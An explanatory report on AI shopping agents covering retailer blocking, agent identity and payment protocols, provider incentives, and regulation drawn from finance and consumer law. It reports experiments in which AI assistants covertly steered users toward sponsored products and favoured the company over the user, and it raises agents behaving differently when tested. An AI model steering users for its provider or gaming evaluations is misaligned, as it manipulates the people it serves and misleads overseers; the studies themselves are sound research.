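Amazon blocks some outside AI programs while building its own shopping assistant. Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025) reports that by November 2025 Amazon had blocked the programs ChatGPT uses to look up live information and search the web. Bloomberg's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Amazon replaced Rufus with its own assistant, Alexa for Shopping, in the main search bar. eBay, which defeated Bidder's Edge in 2000, has since February 2026 banned AI agents that buy for users without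 its permission. Of the retailers described earlier, QVC lets agents complete purchases, while Tapestry and Walmart fall somewhere between eBay and QVC in what they allow.

A calculation helps explain the split. Suppose 100 people use an agent to buy coffee machines from an online marketplace. The marketplace earns 10 on each sale, plus 5 from advertising if the buyer does the browsing. If 80 of them would have come to the marketplace anyway, it loses 400 in advertising by admitting the agent and gains 200 from sales to the other 20. If only 50 would have come anyway, it loses 250 and gains 500.

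Amazon resembles the first case, since many shoppers start there and it sells a lot of advertising. A small shop that sells no advertising has no ad revenue to lose by admitting agents, and it may gain customers. It may still prefer to keep out an agent that compares its prices with other stores' prices, but it is less able than Amazon to do without the customers the agent might bring.

### How an agent identifies itself, gets permission and pays

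Technical standards could give shops and agents options besides a complete ban or full account access. Meta and Sierra, which makes customer-service agents for businesses, announced the Personal Agent Protocol on 6 October 2026. Its backers include Shopify, Stripe and Walmart, according to Dina (2026) in *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents*.

Suppose the woman asks Muse to buy a coffee machine from a shop that uses the protocol. poppy.md's *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026), an independent guide, describes these steps in an October draft:

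1. Muse reads a file at a standard location on the shop's website. The file lists the ways to sign in and the services open to agents.
2. Muse checks stock or asks about returns as a guest, without signing in.
3. If Muse needs her account, she can sign in on the shop's own page. The shop then gives Muse a token, a digital pass that works without her password.
4. She chooses whether Muse may only view her account or also make changes.

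The shop separately decides what agents may do. Personal Agent Protocol's own site, *An open protocol for every company and every personal agent*, gives the example of a hotel that lets any agent search for rooms but requires the guest's approval before an agent books one.

The token shows that the woman gave Muse access to her account, but not that she agreed to buy this machine for 75. The developers plan to add signed approvals and payments tied to them, but version 1.0 has neither, according to PyTorchKR's *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026). Other standards cover those parts of the purchase, as poppy.md's *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP* (2026) explains.

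Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets shops verify the identity of shopping agents. An agent provider keeps a secret key and registers a matching public one. The agent signs its requests with the secret key, and the shop uses the public key to check who sent them and that nobody has altered them. Each signature is valid only for a particular site and a short period, so a thief cannot copy it and use it on another site or after it expires.

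Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records what the user authorised. If she is present, she signs the final basket and its price. If she wants the agent to buy later, she signs limits in advance, such as a coffee machine for no more than 80 by Friday. The agent sends the signed record with the payment. If it spends 95, the record shows that it exceeded its instructions. VentureBeat's *Google's new Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)* reported that no consumer product was known to use the system when it launched in 2025. Muse's single-use virtual cards already offer a simpler way to limit the damage from a stolen payment number.

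These signatures establish who sent a request and what the user approved, but not whether the machine was a good choice or whether the agent looked at cheaper ones.

Every Shopify store now automatically publishes a Personal Agent Protocol file, and Muse looks for one on every site it visits. But when PyTorchKR, a Korean developer community, checked three Shopify stores on 17 November, all three had files written for an older version of the protocol, which an agent built only for version 1.0 could not use. Stripe and Shopify also support Visa's standard. The AP2 specification warns that without a common payment standard, a user's preferred agent might work with only some shops.

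### What a shop can do with an agent's name

A shop that knows which agent is visiting can also treat agents differently, as share wholesalers do with the customers of different brokers. Because AI models vary in how they respond to wording and a product's position on the page, the shop could write one listing for Muse and another for Dots. It could also raise its price for agents that rarely compare offers.

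Identifying agents could also lower prices for their users. If a shop knows that an agent always checks ten rivals, it might offer that agent a price of 72 and charge 78 to people browsing for themselves. The shop could then recover some of the discount from everyone else.

Signing in reveals more, because the shop can then link the agent to the customer's past purchases. An agent could check the price as a guest before its user signs in, then compare it with the signed-in price. This would reveal a price increase aimed at her, but not one applied to everyone who uses Muse. To detect that, Meta would need to compare the price Muse gets with the price shown in an ordinary browser.

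A company that handles sessions for many shops could learn more than any one of them. Neely (2026), in *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol*, warns that such a company would see patterns in demand that could support price discrimination and targeted advertising. He also asks whether an uncertified agent will still be able to reach a business. If not, whoever certifies agents could decide which ones survive, and a startup such as Instinct might depend on the approval of much larger competitors.

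### How the agent's provider earns its money

Once an agent gets into several shops, its provider's income may influence which one it chooses. Suppose two equally good machines are each worth 100 to the woman. One shop sells its machine for 75 and another for 85, so the cheaper machine leaves her 10 better off. The provider might earn:

| Source of income | If she pays 75 | If she pays 85 |
|---|---|---|
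| Monthly subscription | Nothing extra | Nothing extra |
| 5% commission from both shops | 3.75 | 4.25 |
| Commission of 2% from the cheaper shop, 8% from the other | 1.50 | 6.80 |
| Advertising fee of 3 from the more expensive shop | 0 | 3 |
| Its own store sells the more expensive machine, which cost 60 | 0 | 25 |

If shops pay equal commissions, the provider gains only 0.50 by steering her to the worse deal, which is probably less than keeping her as a customer is worth. But if commissions are unequal, it gains 5.30. Differences between shops' rates therefore matter more than whether the provider takes a commission. Even when the rate is uniform, the provider has a reason to leave out shops that refuse to pay.

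A subscription removes the reward for favouring a seller, but the provider still saves money by searching less. Advertising fees often depend on a click or a view, so a provider can earn them by showing a product that the user doesn't want. A provider with its own store gains the most from a single sale, but it also loses the most if a disappointed customer stops shopping there.

OpenAI has used several of these models. When it introduced purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it charged merchants a fee on completed sales and said that product results were "organic and unsponsored". But when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT ranked them partly by whether they offered its checkout. In January 2026, OpenAI announced a test of advertising for US users on its free plan and cheapest paid plan. It promised to label the advertisements, keep them separate from answers and not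 let them influence ChatGPT's recommendations. Dots users pay a subscription, which gives OpenAI less reason to steer them, though the company also has business customers.

Google sells advertising in AI Mode and labels it as sponsored. In January 2026 it began testing Direct Offers, which let advertisers present a discount to someone who seems ready to buy. The discount can save the shopper money, but the discounted price may be higher than another shop's ordinary price. Amazon, which has both a store and an advertising business, began putting advertisements in Rufus in 2024. Meta's promise to keep Muse conversations out of its advertising systems protects privacy but does not remove the incentive that its planned fee on sales creates.

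### Measured steering

Evidence from older intermediaries suggests that these incentives matter. In a 2020 study of online travel agents, which earn commissions from hotels, Matthias Hunold, Reinhold Kesler and Ulrich Laitenberger found that a hotel tended to appear lower in an agent's results when it charged less on other sites. This is consistent with travel agents punishing hotels for offering lower prices elsewhere.

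A 2022 audit of Alexa shows how much an assistant's choice can differ from a shop's own ranking. Abhisek Dash and colleagues made 1,000 product searches by voice and compared Alexa's choices, typically one product per search, with Amazon's desktop results. In about 68% of cases, the desktop search ranked at least one other product as more relevant than Alexa's choice. The researchers also asked people to choose for 30 searches where the results differed, and people preferred the top desktop result about 73% of the time. The study does not establish that Amazon profited from the difference, and Alexa has changed a great deal since.

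Newer experiments test deliberate steering. Francesco Salvi, Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro had about 2,000 people choose an e-book through either a search engine or an AI assistant. They secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. With ordinary search placement, 22.4% of people chose a sponsored book, little more than chance. When the assistant tried to persuade people to choose sponsored books, 61.2% did. Most people did not notice the steering, and a "Sponsored" label did not significantly reduce its effect.

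The researchers picked the sponsored books at random and told the assistants to promote them, so the experiment measures influence rather than harm. A reader also loses little by choosing a less suitable book when somebody else pays for it. But the result casts doubt on whether OpenAI's and Google's labels would protect users if an assistant were allowed to argue for the advertiser. Both companies' stated policies keep advertising separate from the assistant's own advice, which should make the advertising less persuasive.

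Addison Wu, Ryan Liu and colleagues studied what AI assistants do when their instructions create a conflict between the user's interests and the company's. Most models they tested put the company first in at least some situations. In one test, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored option 83% of the time, even though it cost almost twice as much as the alternative. The models differed widely, so a provider's choice of model and instructions can determine how strongly its agent favors the company over the user.

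None of these experiments measures how often Muse, Dots or Alexa for Shopping steers real customers today. Researchers could test this by giving several agents the same request and checking whether each one favours shops that pay its provider. They would need data from the providers on which shops pay and how much. They would also need access to the shops, and a shop that blocks unfamiliar agents could block the researchers' software too.

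## Safeguards from market regulation and consumer law

Financial regulators have long dealt with races for speed, absurd prices and brokers who neglect their customers. Their rules have had mixed success. Consumer law has had less time to adapt to automated buyers, but US states and cities are moving quickly to limit personalized prices.

### Taking away the reward for being first

Budish and colleagues, who explained the speed race in share trading, also proposed a way to end it. In their frequent batch auction, an exchange collects orders for a short time, perhaps a tenth of a second, and then matches them all at a single price. Under the usual rules, the market maker whose offer to sell at £10.01 is 4p out of date loses £40 if any of nine rivals buys before it can cancel. In a batch auction, it has until the end of the interval to cancel. A rival that is 10 microseconds faster benefits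 only if the news breaks in the last 10 microseconds, which is one ten-thousandth of the interval. Even then, the nine rivals would have to outbid one another, which would push the price towards £10.05.

The US exchange IEX instead uses a "speed bump", which Aldridge describes as a uniform delay of 350 microseconds on incoming orders. Everyone waits equally, so the fastest trader still arrives first. But during the delay, IEX can check prices on other exchanges and update orders that customers have tied to the market price.

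Trading in smaller companies' shares became easier after Taiwan's stock exchange gave up batches in 2020. That may not count against batches as short as the one in the example, because Taiwan's were much longer. The exchange had shortened them from 25 seconds to 5 between 2010 and 2014, and even 5 seconds is fifty times the interval in the example. Aldridge explains that prices go stale if the interval is long, while some of the race survives if it is short. Several European venues run batch auctions alongside continuous trading, but they are weak evidence about a market with no continuous price to copy, because a review by the EU's markets regulator found that 99.9% of the orders in them took their price from elsewhere.

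The evidence on speed bumps is also mixed. The exchange NYSE American copied IEX's delay in 2017 and dropped it in 2019, when it still handled less than 1% of US share trading. Canada's TSX Alpha began delaying most incoming orders by a few milliseconds in 2015, but let some market makers' orders skip the delay. A Bank of Canada study found no effect on trading costs across the market, while Haoming Chen, Sean Foley, Michael Goldstein and Thomas Ruf found that the change made trading more expensive overall. Budish, Robin Lee and John Shim point out that exchanges also have a reason to keep the race going, because they sell fast connections to the firms that compete in it.

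An agent provider can end a race between shops to reply first, without anyone's cooperation, by having its agent collect offers for a set time before choosing. Suppose the woman's agent asks three shops for an offer on the coffee machine. One replies in half a second with 95, another after 20 seconds with 82, and a third after 45 seconds with 75. An agent that takes the first acceptable offer, as those in the Microsoft simulation usually did, pays 95, while one that collects offers for a minute pays 75.

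The wait also changes what shops have reason to spend money on. If agents take the first offer, the fastest shop earns 35 on a machine that cost it 60, and its rivals earn nothing until they become faster. If agents wait, replying quickly gives no advantage, and the fastest shop must offer less than 75 to make the sale. At 74, it would still earn 14.

The agent has to keep the offers secret until the minute is up. Otherwise the shops would wait until the last moment and then race to undercut the best offer. Buyers on eBay also bid late because its auctions closed at a fixed time. Alvin Roth and Axel Ockenfels found in 2002 that last-minute bidding was much rarer in Amazon's auctions, which stayed open until ten minutes had passed without a bid.

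Shops could respond with offers that expire after ten seconds. A single shopper who ignored such offers might miss a bargain, but if an AI agent provider with millions of users refused to consider them, shops would probably stop making them.

For concert tickets, the seller has to remove the advantage of arriving first. It could do this by collecting requests for ten minutes and then drawing lots, but ticket brokers would then have a reason to enter the draw many times under different names. In the United States, the BOTS Act of 2016 bans software that evades limits on ticket purchases, but the FTC did not bring its first cases under it until 2021.

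Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić (2026), in *Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment*, make a general case for changing a market's rules as well as its agents. They argue that agents may learn to race, delay or manipulate the order of trades if the rules reward it, even if their developers have tried to make them behave well. They want exchanges to write their matching rules in a mathematical form, so that designers can prove, for example, that the rules leave no possible trade unmade. Such proofs cannot show whether agents will race or collude, because that also depends on how the agents respond to the rules. The July 2026 paper is a position paper with no experiments. Shops have no common trading venue whose rules could be changed, although a provider that collects offers for a minute creates a small one for its own users.

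### Pausing or undoing bad trades

US exchanges use circuit breakers to halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close. They halt it for another 15 minutes at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. Since 2013 a separate rule, limit up-limit down, has covered individual shares. It blocks any trade outside a band around the share's average price over the previous five minutes, usually 5% either way for large companies. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

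If a share has averaged $40, nobody can trade it below $38 until the average moves or a pause gives buyers time to return. This gives some protection to an investor whose stop-loss order might have sold at $20 in 2010. These price bands worked less well on 24 August 2015, when they set off nearly 1,300 pauses, most of them in exchange-traded funds. Market makers price these funds from the shares the funds hold, which is difficult when some of those shares are not trading.

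Halts can also draw prices towards the level that triggers them, which economists call the magnet effect. Someone who plans to sell in the afternoon may sell in the morning in case a halt comes first. On 4 January 2016 China introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall and closure for the day after a 7% fall. The market hit both limits that day and again on 7 January, when it closed within half an hour of opening. Both times, it fell from the first limit to the second within minutes of reopening. Regulators suspended the rule that week.

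The two limits were only two percentage points apart, which probably made the rush worse. US shares hit the 7% limit on four days in March 2020 without reaching 13%, and a working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market.

The equivalent for a shop is pricing software that pauses after a large price change. A limit of 20% a day would have triggered a pause at the first 27% rise in the price of the book about flies. When a price is rising, the shop can freeze it and keep selling, so buyers have less reason to rush in before a halt. When a price has fallen to a penny, though, the shop has to stop selling.

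Exchanges can also cancel trades. In May 2010 they chose the 60% cut-off for cancellations after the crash, but later rules set the limits in advance, so traders know which trades will stand. Under these rules, exchanges cancelled Knight Capital's faulty trades in 2012 only in the six shares whose prices had moved at least 30%, leaving Knight with large losses on the rest. Cancelling more trades would have hurt investors who had done nothing wrong and given firms less reason to test their software.

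Consumers in the EU and Britain can cancel most online orders within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. Since June 2026, shops in the EU have also had to provide a cancellation button on their websites. The right to cancel does not cover hotel bookings, concert tickets for a set date or goods made to order. The United States has no general equivalent for online purchases, so American shoppers depend on each shop's policy.

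Agents could make this right expensive for shops. An agent that buys the coffee machine for 75 and finds it for 70 a week later could return the first and order the cheaper one. If millions of agents did this, shops would raise prices or stop paying for return postage, which EU law usually lets them charge to the customer.

The US market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, is meant to stop bad orders before they reach an exchange. It requires brokers to check every order automatically and block any that would break a preset financial limit or that looks like a mistake. Brokers must control these checks themselves and cannot leave them to the customers whose orders are being checked. Knight had been subject to the rule for about a year when its servers made 4 million unwanted trades. The rule did not prevent them because nobody had connected a financial limit to the systems that sent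 the orders. The SEC's penalty against Knight was its first under the rule.

A shopper's bank or digital wallet can enforce a similar limit that her agent cannot change. With a cap of 80 per purchase and 200 per week, an agent that kept reordering a coffee machine priced at 75 by mistake could buy two before the wallet stopped it. Brokers have been similarly cautious. Finance Magnates' *Claude Powers Nine of Ten Broker AI Agents* describes an industry review in which no broker's AI agent could deposit, withdraw or move a client's money. However, a cap does not make the agent choose good purchases within it, and a seller that learned of the cap could charge exactly 80.

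Asking shoppers to confirm purchases works best if the agent seldom asks. In 2013, Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt found that Google Chrome users clicked past 70% of warnings about a website's security certificate, but less than a quarter of warnings about malware. An agent could buy ordinary groceries without asking and request approval only when something is unusual, such as a price well above last month's.

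### What a provider owes its users

A broker's duty of best execution is the closest existing model for a duty on agent providers. US brokers must use reasonable diligence to find the best market for a customer's order, and those that do not check each order must review their results at least every quarter. The duty does not guarantee the best price. All five brokers in the experiment with 85,000 orders owed it, yet some got their customers far worse prices than others. The SEC proposed its own, stricter version in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025.

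Published statistics can make such a duty easier to enforce. In 2001 US trading venues had to start publishing monthly reports on the prices they gave. Ekkehart Boehmer, Robert Jennings and Li Wei found that brokers then sent more orders to the venues whose reports showed lower costs. The EU also required venues and brokers to publish reports, but these were long and few investors read them, and lawmakers abolished the requirement in 2024. The US reports worked because brokers had the means and the motive to read them. They did not show differences between brokers, however, so in 2024 the SEC voted to require reports from large brokers too and to include smaller orders. It later postponed the deadline to August 2026.

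An agent provider could publish what its users paid for a list of common products, including delivery, next to the lowest price an auditor found for the same item at the same time. It could also report the results separately for shops that pay the provider and shops that do not. If the gap between the two prices were six times as large at shops that pay, the provider would need to explain why. This comparison would work for a particular model of coffee machine but poorly for holidays or furniture, where two offers are seldom the same. A provider could also improve its results by choosing cheap sellers with slow delivery.

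A duty of loyalty would go further and make a provider liable for putting its own interests ahead of the user's. The best evidence comes from financial advice. In 2016 the US Labor Department issued a rule that required brokers to act in the interest of people saving for retirement. A court struck it down in 2018, but many firms had already begun to change. Variable annuities are a retirement product that often paid brokers high commissions. Mark Egan, Shan Ge and Johnny Tang found that sales of the most expensive ones fell by about half, and estimated that investors were better off overall.

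Britain removed the conflict more directly by banning commissions from investment companies to financial advisers at the end of 2012. Within a few years, the share of investment products that people bought without advice rose from about 40% to about two thirds. Some of these buyers may have been glad to avoid the fee, but others probably needed advice and would not pay for it openly. A similar ban for shopping agents could end free ones such as Muse, so people with little money might have to shop without an agent. A narrower rule could let providers take commissions but require the same rate from every shop. In the earlier example, this reduced the provider's gain from 5.30 to 0.50 when it steered the woman to the worse deal.

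In 2019, Lina Khan and David Pozen raised a more basic objection to other scholars' proposals to impose such duties on social media companies. They argued that a company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, and that a company that earns its revenue from advertisers can't easily be loyal to users too. This argument is stronger against a vague duty than against a specific ban on, say, ranking products by commission.

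The Financial Times reported in October 2026 that Anthropic had asked law firms how lawyers press a client's case while still respecting a fair outcome. The company wants guidance on how agents should treat both their users and the other side. According to *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese account of the report, Anthropic is working on norms for negotiation between AI models. It is considering how often agents should consult their users and how to make agents wary of other agents without making them too suspicious. Anthropic declined to comment.

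Anthropic has also explored having users sign a document that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, likens this to a power of attorney. Payment systems such as Google's already record what a user agreed to buy. A signed document could also cover the agent's conduct, including whether it may bluff, what it may reveal and when it must stop and ask the user. It would protect users only if they understood it, and people rarely read the terms they accept online.

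A norm of fairness can also conflict with loyalty. In Anthropic's book-swapping experiment, half the agents were told to be ruthless, and the rest were told to also make sure that everyone got a book they liked. Some of the cooperative agents knowingly accepted a book their own user had ranked lower. The sacrifice was small, since the ruthless agents did only 0.02 better on a scale from 0 to 1. Colleagues may be happy to make that sacrifice for each other, but a car buyer may not want her agent to make it for the dealer. The conflict is sharper if both agents run on Claude. Law firms usually may not act for both sides of a negotiation, but a company that supplies models to everyone would have to do so constantly.

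### Helping people with weaker agents

Colliander reports that, in the same experiment, upgrading an agent from Haiku, Anthropic's cheapest model, to the more powerful Opus helped about six times as much as telling it to be ruthless. This suggests that providers should tell users which model is acting for them, especially if they switch to a cheaper one when demand is high. Participants in Anthropic's earlier market did not seem to notice when they had the weaker agent. The model's name would mean little to most users, though, and a seller that had learned how each model bargains could use it to its advantage. Providers should therefore keep the name from sellers where possible.

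A public benchmark would make the name useful to shoppers. Public grades have changed behaviour elsewhere. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found that restaurants in Los Angeles County got better hygiene scores after they had to display their grades. But David Dranove and colleagues found that when New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart surgery, hospitals and surgeons began to avoid the sickest patients, who would have made their figures worse.

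A provider could likewise train its agent to do well on the test, or have it search harder when it detects that it is being tested. Testers could reduce this risk by using ordinary accounts and buying real products, as the researchers who tested brokers did. Testers would also need to run each agent against several sellers' models, because the agent that negotiates best against one model may do poorly against another.

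According to Colliander, Anthropic's researchers suggest that agents may need licensing exams like those brokers and advisers take, along with a test of whether the agent has understood its client. In that test, an agent could rank ten coffee machines after a short conversation with a user who had ranked them separately. If certificates were expensive, providers that had one would have an advantage over startups that could not afford one, so a regulator would have to keep the cost low.

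Negotiating for shoppers as a group could help people who would never choose a good agent for themselves. In 2018 the British energy regulator Ofgem ran a randomised trial with about 50,000 households on expensive default tariffs. A switching service negotiated a cheaper tariff for the whole group and handled the paperwork. About 22% of the households switched, compared with fewer than 3% of those who received no offer, and those who switched saved about £300 a year on average. Most households still did nothing, but an agent with permission could switch them without their having to act.

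A non-profit could run such an agent without taking money from sellers. Consumer Reports, which tests products for its members in the United States, is already working with researchers at Stanford on agents loyal to consumers. Paying for the computing is difficult, though. In the contest model, an agent that can afford only half as much effort as its opponent gets a smaller share, however loyal it is. A non-profit would probably do best by renting a leading company's model and spending its own money on choosing, testing and instructing it.

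### Laws against hidden and personal prices

New York was the first US state to require businesses to tell customers when a price is based on their personal data. Since November 2025, most businesses that use a customer's data to set a price have had to display the sentence "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". A federal judge had earlier rejected a retail trade group's argument that the requirement violated free speech.

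The notice does not state which data the shop used or whether it charges other people less. A shopper who sees it on every page will probably learn to ignore it. It could be more useful to an agent, which could respond by checking the price again without signing in and asking two other shops for their prices. This would work reliably only if shops put the notice in a form that software can read.

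Lawmakers have since moved from disclosure to bans on what critics call surveillance pricing. Schwartz (2026), in *Yes to California's Bill to Ban Surveillance Pricing*, describes it as offering the same product to two people at different prices on the basis of personal data. By October 2026 Maryland, New Jersey and Connecticut had all enacted restrictions, according to Associated Press' *Consumer apprehension rises as US retailers adopt AI pricing tools* (2026). The main measures are:

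| Place | Measure | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York State | Disclosure of prices set with personal data | In force since November 2025 |
| New York State | Ban on surveillance pricing | Legislature passed it in June and sent it to the governor |
| Maryland and Connecticut | Limits on using personal data to set prices | Enacted |
| New Jersey | Ban covering groceries | Governor signed it in July |
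| Seattle | Ban | Became law in October |
| New York City | Ban, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation | City council passed it in November |
| European Union | Disclosure of prices personalised by automated decisions | In force since 2022 |

New Jersey's law covers data that shops collect online and through in-store sensors, cameras and biometric monitoring (MediaPost, *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries*, 2026). It also stops shops from installing new electronic shelf labels for a year (PYMNTS, *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels*, 2026). New York's legislators left such labels legal (Campbell, *NY lawmakers vote to ban 'surveillance pricing,' but digital price tags survive*, 2026). The evidence so far favours New York's choice. Ioannis Stamatopoulos and colleagues studied a US grocery chain that had installed the labels and found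 almost no increase in short-lived price rises.

New York City's council voted 44 to 5 to ban surveillance pricing. An analyst from Consumer Reports suggests in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026) that companies that have to change their pricing for the city may do so for the whole country. Mayor Zohran Mamdani welcomed the vote but had not yet signed the bill when the privacy group EPIC urged him to in *New York City Becomes the Latest City to Ban Surveillance Pricing*.

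The city's ban exempts genuine, transparent discounts, such as loyalty schemes and reductions for students. These discounts are popular and often help people on low incomes, but shops can also use them to get around the ban. A shop that wants to charge the woman 100 and her neighbour 75 could list the machine at 100 and send him a voucher for 25. The city will have to decide when such a voucher is a genuine discount. Instacart's price tests would also have been hard to challenge under this kind of law if the company assigned prices at random and used no personal data, as it stated.

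Banning personal prices can also hurt buyers, because a ban does not limit the single price that replaces them. In the earlier example, one buyer valued the machine at 100 and another at 70, and the seller charged them 95 and 68. If the seller had no rivals and had to charge one price, it would earn 40 by selling only to the first buyer at 100, but only 20 by selling to both at 70. It would therefore charge 100, and both buyers would be worse off. If competition held the single price to 75, the first buyer would gain 20 from the ban and the second would lose 2. A ban therefore helps buyers most where they, or their agents, can easily switch sellers.

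Laws that make sellers show the full price from the start may help agents more, because missing fees were one reason software could work out the total cost at so few online stores. In an experiment on the ticket site StubHub, Tom Blake, Sarah Moshary, Kane Sweeney and Steven Tadelis found that customers who saw the fees only at checkout spent about a fifth more than those who saw them from the start. Since May 2025 an FTC rule has required sellers to show full prices for live-event tickets and short stays, and Britain has banned hidden mandatory fees more widely since April 2025. Shops could go further and publish totals that software can read and an auditor can verify. In one simulation, this led sellers to compete harder on price than giving the buyer a calculator did.

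Britain's Competition and Markets Authority can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law. Its 2026 guidance on AI agents says businesses are as responsible for what an agent does as for what an employee does, even if another company built the agent. This matches the Air Canada case. The guidance should make companies more careful about what their chatbots promise, but it does not require an agent provider to find its user the best deal.

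The European Commission planned to propose a Digital Fairness Act in the last quarter of 2026. Its preparatory work covers manipulative website design, subscriptions that are hard to cancel and unfair personalisation, including in pricing. The European Parliament and national governments would still have to agree on the text, so any new duties are probably years away.

None of these laws deals directly with sellers whose separate AI agents learn to keep prices high. California's law on shared pricing software, in force since January 2026, bars companies from using a common algorithm as part of an agreement that restrains competition. Two shops that each run their own model and never communicate have made no agreement. The laws on personal prices may have a similar gap, because most concern data about a person. A shop that charges every Muse user 78 and every Dots user 75 could argue that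 it knows nothing about the people.
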